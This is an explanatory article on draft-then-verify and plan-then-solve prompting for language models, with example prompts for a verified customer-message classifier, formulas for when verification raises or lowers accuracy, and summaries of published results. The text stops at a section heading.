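# Draft-then-verify and plan-then-solve prompting for language models: how they work and where they help

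## The two schemes and the prompts they are compared with

Draft-then-verify and plan-then-solve are two ways of splitting one request to a language model into stages. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on all the text before it, starting with the prompt supplied by a user or another program. In draft-then-verify, one stage proposes an answer and a later stage confirms or changes it. In plan-then-solve, the model first lists the steps to a solution, then carries them out.

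For example, a company might sort customer messages into billing, account access, technical fault and cancellation. A customer writes, "You took my March payment twice, and now I can't log in to ask for it back." The drafting stage returns "account access". The verifying stage receives the message, the draft and the company's definitions of the labels. The definitions put every disputed charge under billing, whatever else the customer mentions, so the verifying stage changes the label to "billing". If the draft had already been "billing", the verifier should have kept it, but verifiers sometimes change correct labels.

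Suppose a plan-then-solve prompt contains this word problem: "A library has 48 chairs, lends 15 to a school and then buys 2 packs of 6 chairs. How many chairs are in the library now?" The plan might be to subtract the chairs on loan, work out how many chairs the packs hold, and add the two results. The solution then follows the plan: 48 − 15 = 33, 2 × 6 = 12, 33 + 12 = 45.

"Draft and verify" is also the name of a different method, which speeds up token generation. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) describes a draft model that proposes several tokens and a verifier that checks them in a single pass.

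### The simpler prompts

Either scheme takes more computation than a plain question, so its value depends on how much it improves on a simpler prompt. The simplest is direct prompting, which asks for the answer in one request, with no instruction to reason, plan or check. A prompt is "zero-shot" when it gives no worked examples and "few-shot" when it gives some.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting asks the model to write intermediate reasoning before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems, with the working written out, ahead of the new one, a method called few-shot CoT. Later that year, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) introduced zero-shot CoT, which replaces the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step." They tested OpenAI's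 text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. It solved 10.4% of them with direct prompting, 15.6% with eight examples without working, 40.7% with zero-shot CoT and 48.7% with few-shot CoT.

Self-consistency builds on CoT by sampling many solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports that sampling 40 solutions per problem raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can match and count, such as numbers or labels.

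Here is the library question under each prompt, with invented replies.

| Prompt | What the request adds to the question | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, zero-shot | "Give only the final answer." | 45 |
| Direct, few-shot | Solved problems, answers only | 45 |
| Zero-shot CoT | "Let's think step by step." | 48 − 15 leaves 33. Two packs of 6 make 12. 33 + 12 = 45. |
| Few-shot CoT | Solved problems with their working | Working in the style of the examples, then 45 |
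| Self-consistency | A CoT prompt, run five times | 45, 45, 39, 45, 45, so the vote gives 45 |
| Plan-then-solve | "Make a plan, then carry it out." | Three planned steps, then the working, then 45 |

Reasoning models make these distinctions less clear because they have learned in training to reason at length before answering, without being told to. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the first OpenAI models of this kind, released in September 2024, as an extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide describes reasoning models as generally slower and more expensive than its other models. The CoT instruction is mostly redundant for them, and The Decoder reported OpenAI's advice to leave out "think step by step" altogether. The reasoning may also contain a check. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of a Chinese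 reasoning model, shows how phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" mark where the model goes back over what it has already written. A separate verifying stage may then repeat work the model has already done.

A model asked for a direct answer may still write out its reasoning first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at 20 published comparisons between CoT and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning when asked for a direct answer. They then told 29 openly available models to show no working under any circumstances, and still got long answers a third of the time. To get an answer without written reasoning, they had to write the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

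### One response or several calls

Researchers developed the two schemes in 2023. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the step-by-step sentence with an instruction to devise a plan and carry it out. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), the model drafts an answer, writes questions to test its facts, answers them and then revises the draft.

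A stage in any of these methods can be part of a single response or a separate model call, and published descriptions do not always make clear which. Plan-and-solve, for instance, is described as having two steps, but the model writes both the plan and the solution in its first response. The second call only extracts the final number.

Within a single response, the model always generates the later stage with the earlier one in its context, because every token depends on the text before it. Separate calls need an orchestrator, which is ordinary program code that selects the next call and its input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls such code a "harness", including the parts that run tools and track state. *BayesFlow* (2026) gives a small Python example for GSM8K. The program extracts the final number from several solutions, makes a new call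 that asks for the problem to be solved by a different method, and looks for a consensus among the numbers. The prompt for the new call contains the problem but none of the earlier solutions.

The main thing an orchestrator makes possible is withholding the draft from the verifier. A verifier that cannot see the draft cannot copy it, so Dhuliawala and colleagues built versions that hide the draft from the calls answering the test questions. Passing everything along carries a different risk. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, shows how a word like "previous" can refer to one thing for the model that drafts and another for the model that checks.

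### Why a second stage could help, and why it could fail

A second stage might help simply because it adds tokens, and a model does more computation when it writes more tokens. Wei and colleagues tested whether this alone explains the success of CoT by having models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning. Accuracy was about the same as with direct prompting, and this was also true when the reasoning came after the answer. These were few-shot experiments on models from 2022, but they suggest that extra text helps because of its content, and only if it comes before the answer. A verifier that writes little more than "checked, looks fine" should therefore add tokens without improving accuracy much.

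A stage can also focus on one subtask. "Plan-and-Solve Prompting" examined 100 arithmetic problems under zero-shot CoT and found calculation errors in 7, a missing step in 12 and a misunderstanding of the problem in 27. Writing a plan directly addresses missing steps, but it is a much less obvious remedy for the more common misunderstandings, since a model that has misread the question can write an orderly plan for the wrong problem.

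Moving the check into a new call, where the draft arrives as somebody else's text, may help less than results on planted errors suggest. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of the second accuracy to the first, so a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. But when the models were shown mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected, which are the kind a verifier faces in a working system, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, even though the mistakes were presented as coming from outside.

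*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the fresh look more directly, though again with planted errors, placing 150 of them in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece either in the session that held its history or in a new session that held only the finished piece. On a combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms, reviews in the new session scored 28.6%, clearly higher than the 21.7% for a second review in the old session. A single review in the old session scored 27.1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the new session's score.

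The argument against a second stage is that the same model runs it, so whatever led the model to a wrong answer may well lead it to approve that answer. In Self-Refine, ChatGPT reported that everything looked good in 94% of cases when giving feedback on mathematics, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. A model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked GPT-4 to review its GSM8K answers with no outside information about which were right. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

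Ekekezie recommends using a different model as the verifier because models tend to favour their own output, but a different model is less independent than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that those answering a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree with each other more often when both are wrong.

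### Measures

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Two further rates show how a verification stage changes it. The repair rate is the share of wrong drafts that verification corrects, and the break rate is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts are right. With a repair rate of 40% and a break rate of 5%, verification corrects 40 answers but makes 45 wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

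Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages concern billing, and a classifier applies the billing label to 80 messages, 60 of them correctly. If all other labels are treated as "not billing", the classifier makes 60 mistakes (20 false alarms and 40 misses), so its accuracy is 94%. A program that never used the billing label would score 90%.

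Precision and recall bring out the difference. Precision is the share of the messages labelled billing that really concern billing, here 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of the true billing messages that the classifier found, 60 of 100, or 60%. F1, the combined score in Song's experiment, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives about 67% here. Because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, a classifier cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything as billing. With several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and average the results, which gives a rare class the same weight as a common one.

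Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. In the billing example it is 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.836, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63. The program that never used the billing label gets a kappa of 0. Kappa can also compare two judges when neither has the official answer. Ariel and colleagues used a language model to decide which replies contained reasoning. The model's kappa was 0.71 with one human rater and 0.72 with the other, and the two humans' kappa with each other was 0.67.

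### Better than what?

A workflow can beat either direct prompting or CoT without beating the other. In Kojima and colleagues' experiments, a workflow that solved 30% of GSM8K would have tripled the score of direct prompting but still scored below zero-shot CoT, which adds the words "Let's think step by step." On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, direct prompting scored 68.8% and zero-shot CoT 64.6%, so a workflow that scored 66% would beat CoT but not direct prompting.

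Published studies test different claims. The plan-and-solve experiments compared planning with CoT and other reasoning prompts, and had no direct-prompting condition. Self-Refine's main comparison was with the same model's output before any feedback. When a study does compare a method with direct prompting, the result depends heavily on how the researchers obtained the direct answer. Ariel and colleagues tested CoT on competition mathematics with Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. CoT scored 2.7 points higher than asking for the answer alone, and 16.0 points higher than answers the researchers had cut short.

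## How to build a draft-then-verify classifier

A draft-then-verify classifier consists of label definitions, a prompt that drafts a label, a prompt that checks the draft, a rule for disagreements, and code that returns one label. Suppose a company sorts customer messages into billing, technical and account, and a customer writes, "I was charged twice and now the app won't open." Both billing and technical fit this message, so the draft could easily be wrong.

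### Define the labels

Both prompts depend on the category definitions. If the definitions don't specify where a message about both a charge and a crash belongs, the drafting and verifying calls will both produce guesses, and nobody can tell which is right.

Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, had this difficulty with 1,881 messages that tutors wrote in online maths lessons. Each message needed exactly one of 11 labels, but a tutor's "What next?" could be prompting, scaffolding or probing the student's thinking. Their codebook (a written guide to the labels) therefore listed what each label includes and excludes, with examples that nearly fit. A short codebook for the customer messages might look like this:

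```
billing: The customer disputes or asks about a charge, refund or invoice.
  Not for changing a saved card (account).
technical: The app or website crashes, won't load or shows an error.
  Not for forgotten passwords (account).
account: The customer has a password problem, or wants to change
  personal details or close the account.
If several labels fit, choose billing first, then technical, then account.
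```

The last line makes "billing" the right label for the example. That rule is a business decision that no model could work out from the message. If the technical team also needs to see these messages, the company should allow two labels per message, because a verifier can't fix a labeling scheme that forces the wrong choice.

Definitions often need changing once a model has applied them to real data. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), Dunivin, Noori and colleagues used GPT-4o to label about 3,000 emails in which Apache Software Foundation members assessed the foundation's newer open-source projects. The model applied the label "Policy Compliance" to emails that only debated whether something was a policy. Such emails were rare in the researchers' 120 test examples, so they noticed the pattern only when they audited the full results. They then tightened their definitions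 to require a claim about the project itself, and corrected some of their own labels.

### Draft a label

The drafting prompt can be short:

```
Choose one label for the customer message, using these definitions.
[definitions]
Message: "I was charged twice and now the app won't open."
Quote the words that decide the label. Then write the label on the last line.
```

The prompt asks for a quotation before the answer, so the model might quote "the app won't open" and then answer "technical". The quotation comes first because reasoning given after an answer didn't improve it in Wei and colleagues' experiments. A reason given afterwards could still help the verifier or a person reading the logs.

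The company also has to decide which drafts to verify. Dunivin and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question for each label and sent only the "yes" answers to a second model call, the critic. Only 15% of the answers were "yes", so this avoided 85% of the checking calls. The critic can't recover a label that the first call missed, so they recommend making the first call lean toward "yes". When a label is common, they also suggest auditing a sample of the "no" answers, and running the critic on the "no" answers if many in the sample are wrong.

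The company's classifier picks one of three labels, so every draft is a "yes" to one label and a "no" to the other two, and the company can't copy this method directly. But it could verify only the drafts whose labels are often wrong, such as "technical" if an audit finds most of the mistakes there.

A more elaborate option is a gate, a small statistical model that predicts from the draft and the model's confidence whether a second look will help. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested gates on 29 open models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it reconsidered every answer, but rose to 86.0% with a gate. On a causal reasoning test, another Qwen model rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it reconsidered every answer, but the gate eliminated the entire gain. Zhang treats the gate results as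 exploratory. Training a gate also requires labelled examples, which a company may prefer to use for improving its definitions.

### What the verifier sees

Here is a verifying prompt that includes the draft label:

```
Proposed label: technical
Check the proposed label against these definitions.
[definitions]
Message: "I was charged twice and now the app won't open."
Keep the label unless a definition or the order of labels contradicts it.
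Give your reason in one sentence. Then write KEEP or CHANGE, and the final label.
```

Showing the verifier the proposed label keeps its task narrow, but may also anchor it, pulling its judgment towards that label. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied models that score a piece of work while an earlier score is still in the prompt. It tested remedies on a numerical task, where neither chain-of-thought prompting nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. Telling the verifier to ignore the proposed label may therefore do little, so it is safer to leave the label out.

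If the verifier does not see the draft label, it classifies the message again and the program compares the two answers. The draft label then cannot bias the verifier, but the same model may repeat its mistake.

You could also give the verifier the rationale, here the quoted words "the app won't open", which would make it easier to detect that the draft didn't account for the charge. Dunivin et al. and Ahtisham et al. both included the rationale. But a plausible rationale may lead the verifier to accept a wrong label.

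Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked three small commercial models and 19 students whether answers to 40 competition-style maths problems were right. They compared judgments made with and without the working.

| Who judged | Accuracy from the answer alone | Accuracy with the working |
|---|---|---|
| Models, no room to reason | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, short reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |
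| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |

The jump in the first row is partly due to how the researchers picked the problems, which they chose so that quick judgments from the answer alone would be right about half the time. The second row, where the working added about 6 points, is a better guide for a verifier that reasons before its verdict.

Zhu and colleagues also found that justifications can become more misleading as a model improves. They followed one open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training on grade-school maths problems. Among wrong answers that had passed a check of the answer alone, model judges that read the working caught 71.7% before Tulu was trained on people's preferences and 60.2% afterwards. The researchers suspect that more fluent writing hides the errors. For a classifier, a quotation is probably a safer rationale than an argument, because the verifier can compare it with the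 message and is less likely to be persuaded by it.

The verifier can be the model that drafted the labels or a different one. Ahtisham and colleagues tried three models in every combination. Models checking their own labels did better on average, but some mixed pairs did better still and others made the labels worse. Results also depended on which model drafted and which verified, so a company that wants a second model as verifier has to test that exact pair in those roles.

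### What the verifier checks

The shortest verification instruction is to ask whether the label is correct, but this may not catch the mistake in the example. The draft contains no false statement, since the app really won't open, and the mistake is in what it left out.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that models are bad at noticing omissions unless the prompt mentions them. They planted errors in written reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures, then asked models to find them. A generic prompt caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt that listed the possible types of error caught 79%, and both prompts raised false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning. A third prompt, aimed at omissions, caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound reasoning. The wording mattered much less for catching contradictions and invented details. The percentages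 won't carry over from moral arguments about images to customer messages, but a list of likely errors looks like a better starting point than a generic prompt or one aimed at a single type of error.

Checking against a rubric means asking the verifier to apply the definitions, as the prompt above does. Ahtisham and colleagues used this approach, with the model choosing to retain or revise each label. It needs no record of past mistakes, so it suits a new classifier. Once the company has audited some drafts, it can add the confusions it found:

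```
Common mistakes:
- Choosing technical because the app fails, and overlooking a disputed charge.
- Choosing technical when the customer has forgotten a password.
```

Dunivin and colleagues built their critic's instructions in this way, from audits of 60 positive drafts for each label. For "Mentor Engagement", the first call often accepted emails that merely mentioned a mentor, so they told the critic to be suspicious of those. The critic also rejected too many labels, because it tended to overturn a label when it found a fault in one of several reasons for it. They added a rule that the label stands if any of the reasons stands and put it in the prompt twice, but the critic still broke it sometimes. An earlier version with a rigid decision tree had worked less well.

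How often the verifier changes a label also depends on how the instruction is worded. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of an instruction to reconsider their BoolQ answers, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check and change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. The additional changes that models made when pushed to switch introduced more errors than they corrected.

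A verifier can also be too cautious. In another of Zhang's experiments, OLMo-3-7B checked its own answers to grade-school maths problems, with the previous answer as the default. Only 533 of its 1,319 answers were right, but the check didn't fix any wrong answers or spoil any right ones. The second stage was useless, though it would have looked harmless to anyone who measured only accuracy.

### Chain-of-verification

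Chain-of-verification replaces the single verdict with a set of smaller questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues designed it to remove factual errors from longer answers, but its four steps also fit the customer message:

1. The model drafts an answer, "technical".
2. It reads the draft and writes questions to test it, such as "What does the customer report about payments?" and "What happens when the customer tries to use the app?"
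3. It answers the questions. The customer reports a double charge, and the app won't open.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a final answer. Under the company's definitions, that is "billing".

The variants differ mainly in how they handle the third step. In the joint version, one prompt that includes the draft produces both the questions and their answers. The two-step version answers all the questions in a new call that doesn't contain the draft. The factored version gives each question its own call, so the answers can't influence one another either. The "factor+revise" version adds calls that compare each answer with the draft before the model rewrites the draft.

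In the original experiments, the model answered the questions from memory. A classifier has to include the customer's message in each call that answers a question, because the model needs the message to answer.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. In two of the tasks, the model wrote lists, such as politicians born in a given city, and in another it wrote short biographies. The researchers scored the lists by precision and the biographies by FActScore, the percentage of stated facts that an automatic fact-checker finds supported.

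| Method | Precision, Wikidata lists | Precision, Wikipedia category lists | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on all three tasks. The F1 score on general-knowledge questions with several answers also rose, from 0.39 to 0.48. Part of the improvement on lists came from deleting doubtful names. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. A classifier that must return a label can't raise its score by leaving out doubtful answers.

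The factored version was also more precise on the Wikipedia lists with open questions (0.22) than with yes-or-no questions (0.19). The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. "What does the customer report about payments?" is therefore a better test than "Is this a technical problem?"

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on newer models in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. Using eight open models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, they compared chain-of-verification questions with plain self-critique, in which the model rereads its full solution and judges it. For the chain-of-verification check, each model wrote up to five questions about its solution, answered each in a separate call that contained the problem but not the solution, and then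 judged the solution against the answers.

The questions caught 59% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55% for self-critique. Both methods accepted 89% of the right ones, a measure called specificity. Results varied widely between models. For Qwen-14B, the questions raised recall of wrong solutions from 21% to 52% but lowered specificity from 97% to 90%. Recall fell for three of the eight models, including both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which were already good at self-critique.

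All of these were reasoning tasks in mathematics, science and common sense, where a solution has several steps to ask about. A label gives much less to ask about, so the 4-point advantage may not carry over to classification. For the largest model, verification with these questions also took about 10,000 tokens per problem over all rounds, compared with about 500 for a first solution.

Samanta and colleagues also had the models verify and correct their work repeatedly. With each round, the verifier accepted a smaller share of the correct solutions it was given. Part of this decline is a selection effect, since a correct solution reaches a second round only if the verifier has already rejected it once. Even so, the decline is a reason to check each label only once.

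### Settle disagreements and return one label

In the example, the draft label is "technical" and the verifier's label is "billing". The simplest policy is to use the verifier's label whenever the two differ. This requires no extra steps, but every false alarm, where the verifier changes a correct draft, produces an error because each message has only one correct label.

A third call can choose between the two labels:

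```
Two reviewers chose different labels for this message.
Reviewer 1: billing
Reviewer 2: technical
Decide which label the definitions support.
[definitions]
Message: "I was charged twice and now the app won't open."
Give your reason in one sentence. Then write the label.
```

The program should shuffle the two labels before the third call, so that their order doesn't reveal which one came from the verifier. Ahtisham and colleagues hid the source of each label from a human judge when they prepared their reference labels. One of the researchers and Google's Gemini model disagreed on 501 of the tutors' messages, and an outside reviewer chose between the two labels for each message. The reviewer sided with Gemini in 53% of cases, so always trusting the researcher or always trusting Gemini would have gone against the reviewer about half the time. A third call to the same model would be less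 independent than that reviewer.

The last option is to send disagreements to a person. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which a model labels everything, a verifier scores the labels, and the scores determine which ones people redo. But people can be anchored by a model's labels too. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from a language model swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers went through 60 labels drafted by GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed them all. The paper describes this as confirmation rather than independent agreement.

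People take longer to label text when they can't see the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people first corrected a model's emotion labels for 40 pieces of text, then labelled texts without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The extra time is manageable if people review only the disagreements. They could also see both labels in random order, as Ahtisham and colleagues' reviewer did.

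Whichever policy the company picks, its program should check that the result is exactly "billing", "technical" or "account" before passing it on, and fall back on the draft or a person if it isn't. It helps to ask for a verdict that a program can read easily. Dunivin and colleagues had their critic explain its reasoning and then end with a small block of structured data containing "true" or "false". The program should also save the draft, the verdict and the final label, because the company will need all three to find out whether the verifier helps.

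### When verification raises accuracy

Suppose the company lets the verifier overturn drafts and tests the classifier on messages whose right labels it knows. Call the draft accuracy a. The share of drafts that are wrong is then 1 − a, and verification adds (1 − a) × repair rate to the accuracy by correcting some of them. It also takes away a × break rate by spoiling some of the right ones. Changing one wrong label to another wrong label makes no difference. So:

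net change in accuracy = (1 − a) × repair rate − a × break rate

Zhang gives the same formula, and *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had earlier split self-correction into the chance of keeping a right answer and the chance of fixing a wrong one. Here is the result for 1,000 messages when the repair rate is 30% and the break rate is 5%:

| | Draft accuracy 80% | Draft accuracy 95% |
|---|---|---|
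| Wrong drafts | 200 | 50 |
| Repaired | 60 | 15 |
| Right drafts | 800 | 950 |
| Broken | 40 | 47.5 |
| Right after verification | 820 | 917.5 |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 91.75% |

The same verifier helps the weaker classifier and harms the stronger one, which has few mistakes to repair and many right answers to break. Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even point:

a = repair rate / (repair rate + break rate)

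With these rates, the break-even accuracy is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 85.7%. Verification helps below that accuracy and hurts above it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same expression for the accuracy approached on a single question over many rounds of correction, if the two rates stay constant. A classifier that starts at 95% would then keep losing accuracy with more rounds. To break even at 95% with a repair rate of 30%, the verifier would need a break rate below 1.6%.

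Two of Zhang's results show how much initial accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% on grade-school maths. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 25.5 points. Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on BoolQ. It also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5% of its right ones, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had few wrong answers to correct.

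Suppose a classifier's verifier had the same averages as in Samanta and colleagues' comparison, and the program replaced every label the verifier rejected. With a specificity of 89%, the break rate would be 11%. Even if every wrong label the verifier caught were corrected, the break-even point from the formula would be about 84% with chain-of-verification questions and 83% with self-critique. Neither method would help a classifier that is already 90% accurate.

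Both rates can change when the drafts do, so the company should measure them again after any such change. If it improves its drafting prompt, for example, the easy mistakes will probably disappear first, and the verifier may repair a smaller share of those that remain. The company may also want to give some errors more weight, for instance if losing a billing complaint does more harm than misplacing a technical one.

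Sending disagreements to a person can raise accuracy. In the 95% example, the verifier disagrees with at least 62 or 63 of the 1,000 drafts, and most of those drafts are right. If a person settles them all correctly, keeping the verifier's repairs and rejecting its mistakes, accuracy rises to at least 96.5% instead of falling to 91.75%.

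## What verification does to classification accuracy

Verification has improved accuracy in some published experiments and reduced it in others. Labels usually improved when models checked them against written definitions, but accuracy usually fell when researchers simply questioned a model's answer, in some cases by half or more.

### Checking labels against a codebook

Ahtisham and colleagues measured some of the largest gains, on their 1,881 tutoring messages. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled the messages, then checked their own labels (self-verification) and one another's against the codebook. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa between the results and reference labels for each of the 11 labels, then averaged the figures.

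| Condition | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| No verification | 0.32 |
| Verification by the same model | 0.64 |
| Verification by another model | 0.44 |

Self-verification raised kappa by a median of about 0.20 to 0.30. The biggest gains were on labels that depend on the tutor's intent, such as "Prompting" and "Revoicing" (restating a student's idea), where kappa had often been below 0.20. Verification added little for praise and emotional support, which are easier to recognise from the words alone and already had kappas above 0.60.

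Among the mixed pairs, Gemini often improved Claude's labels, while GPT-5 sometimes made Gemini's worse. The paper is inconsistent about Claude checking GPT-5, listing that pair both among those that consistently improved the reasoning-related labels and among those that lowered agreement.

These results call for caution because Gemini helped produce the reference labels. About 88% of the labels are ones Gemini had given, either because the researcher agreed with it or because the outside reviewer settled a dispute in its favour. The researchers saw no evidence of bias, since Gemini did not do much better than the other models as an annotator. But after self-verification it had the highest average kappa, 0.77, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5. The paper also reports that all three models were above 0.60 after self-verification, which is inconsistent with the overall average of 0.64. If the models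 count equally, Claude's average would have to be about 0.42.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from checking. More room to reason before the first label might have fixed some of the same mistakes, but none of the conditions gave the models that room.

Dunivin and colleagues gave their critic more specific help by describing the mistakes GPT-4o had made when labelling the Apache emails. F1 rose for all four labels whose "yes" answers the critic reviewed.

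| Label | F1 before | F1 after | Wrong "yes" answers removed | Right "yes" answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor Engagement | 0.55 | 0.79 | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 |
| Technical and Market | 0.52 | 0.69 | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 |
| Cultural Alignment | 0.83 | 0.88 | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 |
| Policy Compliance | 0.83 | 0.87 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 |

The last two columns cover the 60 "yes" answers per label that a researcher audited, with counts calculated from the published rates. Removing a wrong "yes" corrects the answer and removing a right one introduces an error, so these columns give the critic's repair rate and break rate. For Mentor Engagement, the critic repaired 84% of the wrong answers but broke 25% of the right ones. This was still a large improvement because more than half of the "yes" answers had been wrong. At the same two rates, the critic would have done harm if more than about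 77% of the "yes" answers had been right.

The researchers tested the critic on the same collection of emails in which they had found these mistakes. Their F1 scores combine 150 randomly chosen emails with the audited "yes" answers, which also shaped the critic's instructions. This overlap matters most for the rare labels. GPT-4o applied Mentor Engagement to only 7 of the 150 random emails, so the estimate for that label depends heavily on the audit. The gains might be smaller on new emails.

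The study also does not show whether a second call was necessary. The critic's prompt contained lessons from the audit, and the researchers did not test whether a first call given the same lessons would have done as well.

### Checking an intent classifier

In both of those studies, a language model produced the labels. Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, used language models to check a conventional text classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples. The classifier sorts Russian-language messages in a company's support chat into about 250 intents, such as asking for a product's price. The language models were given the message and a description of the predicted intent, and judged whether the two matched. Tsymbalov compared the verdicts of the language models and of the company's regular annotators with those of experts on 18,000 predictions.

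| Who checked | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions caught | Accuracy of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular annotators | 78% | 83% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 46% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87% | 63% | 81% |

Llama had the highest accuracy even though it missed more than half of the classifier's mistakes. It accepted nearly every prediction, which gives high accuracy when most predictions are right. Its accuracy may not be comparable with the annotators', because the published rates are consistent only if about 80% of the predictions were right in Llama's results and about 60% in the annotators'. If about 60% had been right in both, Llama's accuracy would be about 77%, lower than the annotators'.

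A lenient verifier could still be the better choice for an accurate classifier. Suppose a program replaced every rejected label, and every replacement for a wrong label was correct. Llama's verdicts would then raise the accuracy of any classifier that starts below about 95%, while the annotators' verdicts would do so only for classifiers below about 79%, because the annotators rejected so many correct predictions.

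But finding the right replacement is harder than rejecting a wrong label. In a separate test on 12,000 messages, the models had to choose among the classifier's five most likely intents or decline to choose. Qwen2.5 chose an intent for 52% of the messages and was right in 54% of those cases. Llama chose one for 66% of the messages but was right in only 41% of those cases. With this many intents, sending a rejected label to a person would make more sense than letting the verifier replace it.

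Tsymbalov also tried sending only the doubtful cases to people. The models answered "yes" or "no" immediately, and the program read the probability they gave to each answer. If neither probability was high enough, a person judged the case. The best version averaged the probabilities from Llama and a specially trained Qwen2.5, and gave both models relevant support documents. It judged 65% of the predictions itself and got 83% of those right, slightly more than the annotators' 82% on the same share.

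This method worked less well when the model reasoned first. Reasoning pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 whether or not the conclusion was right, so they no longer showed which cases were doubtful. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5 handled 54% of the predictions with 85% accuracy. With reasoning, it handled 47% with 76% accuracy.

Tsymbalov did not measure the classifier's accuracy after the checks, so the study gives direct evidence about how good the verdicts are but only indirect evidence about how much they would improve the labels.

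### Giving uncertain labels a second look

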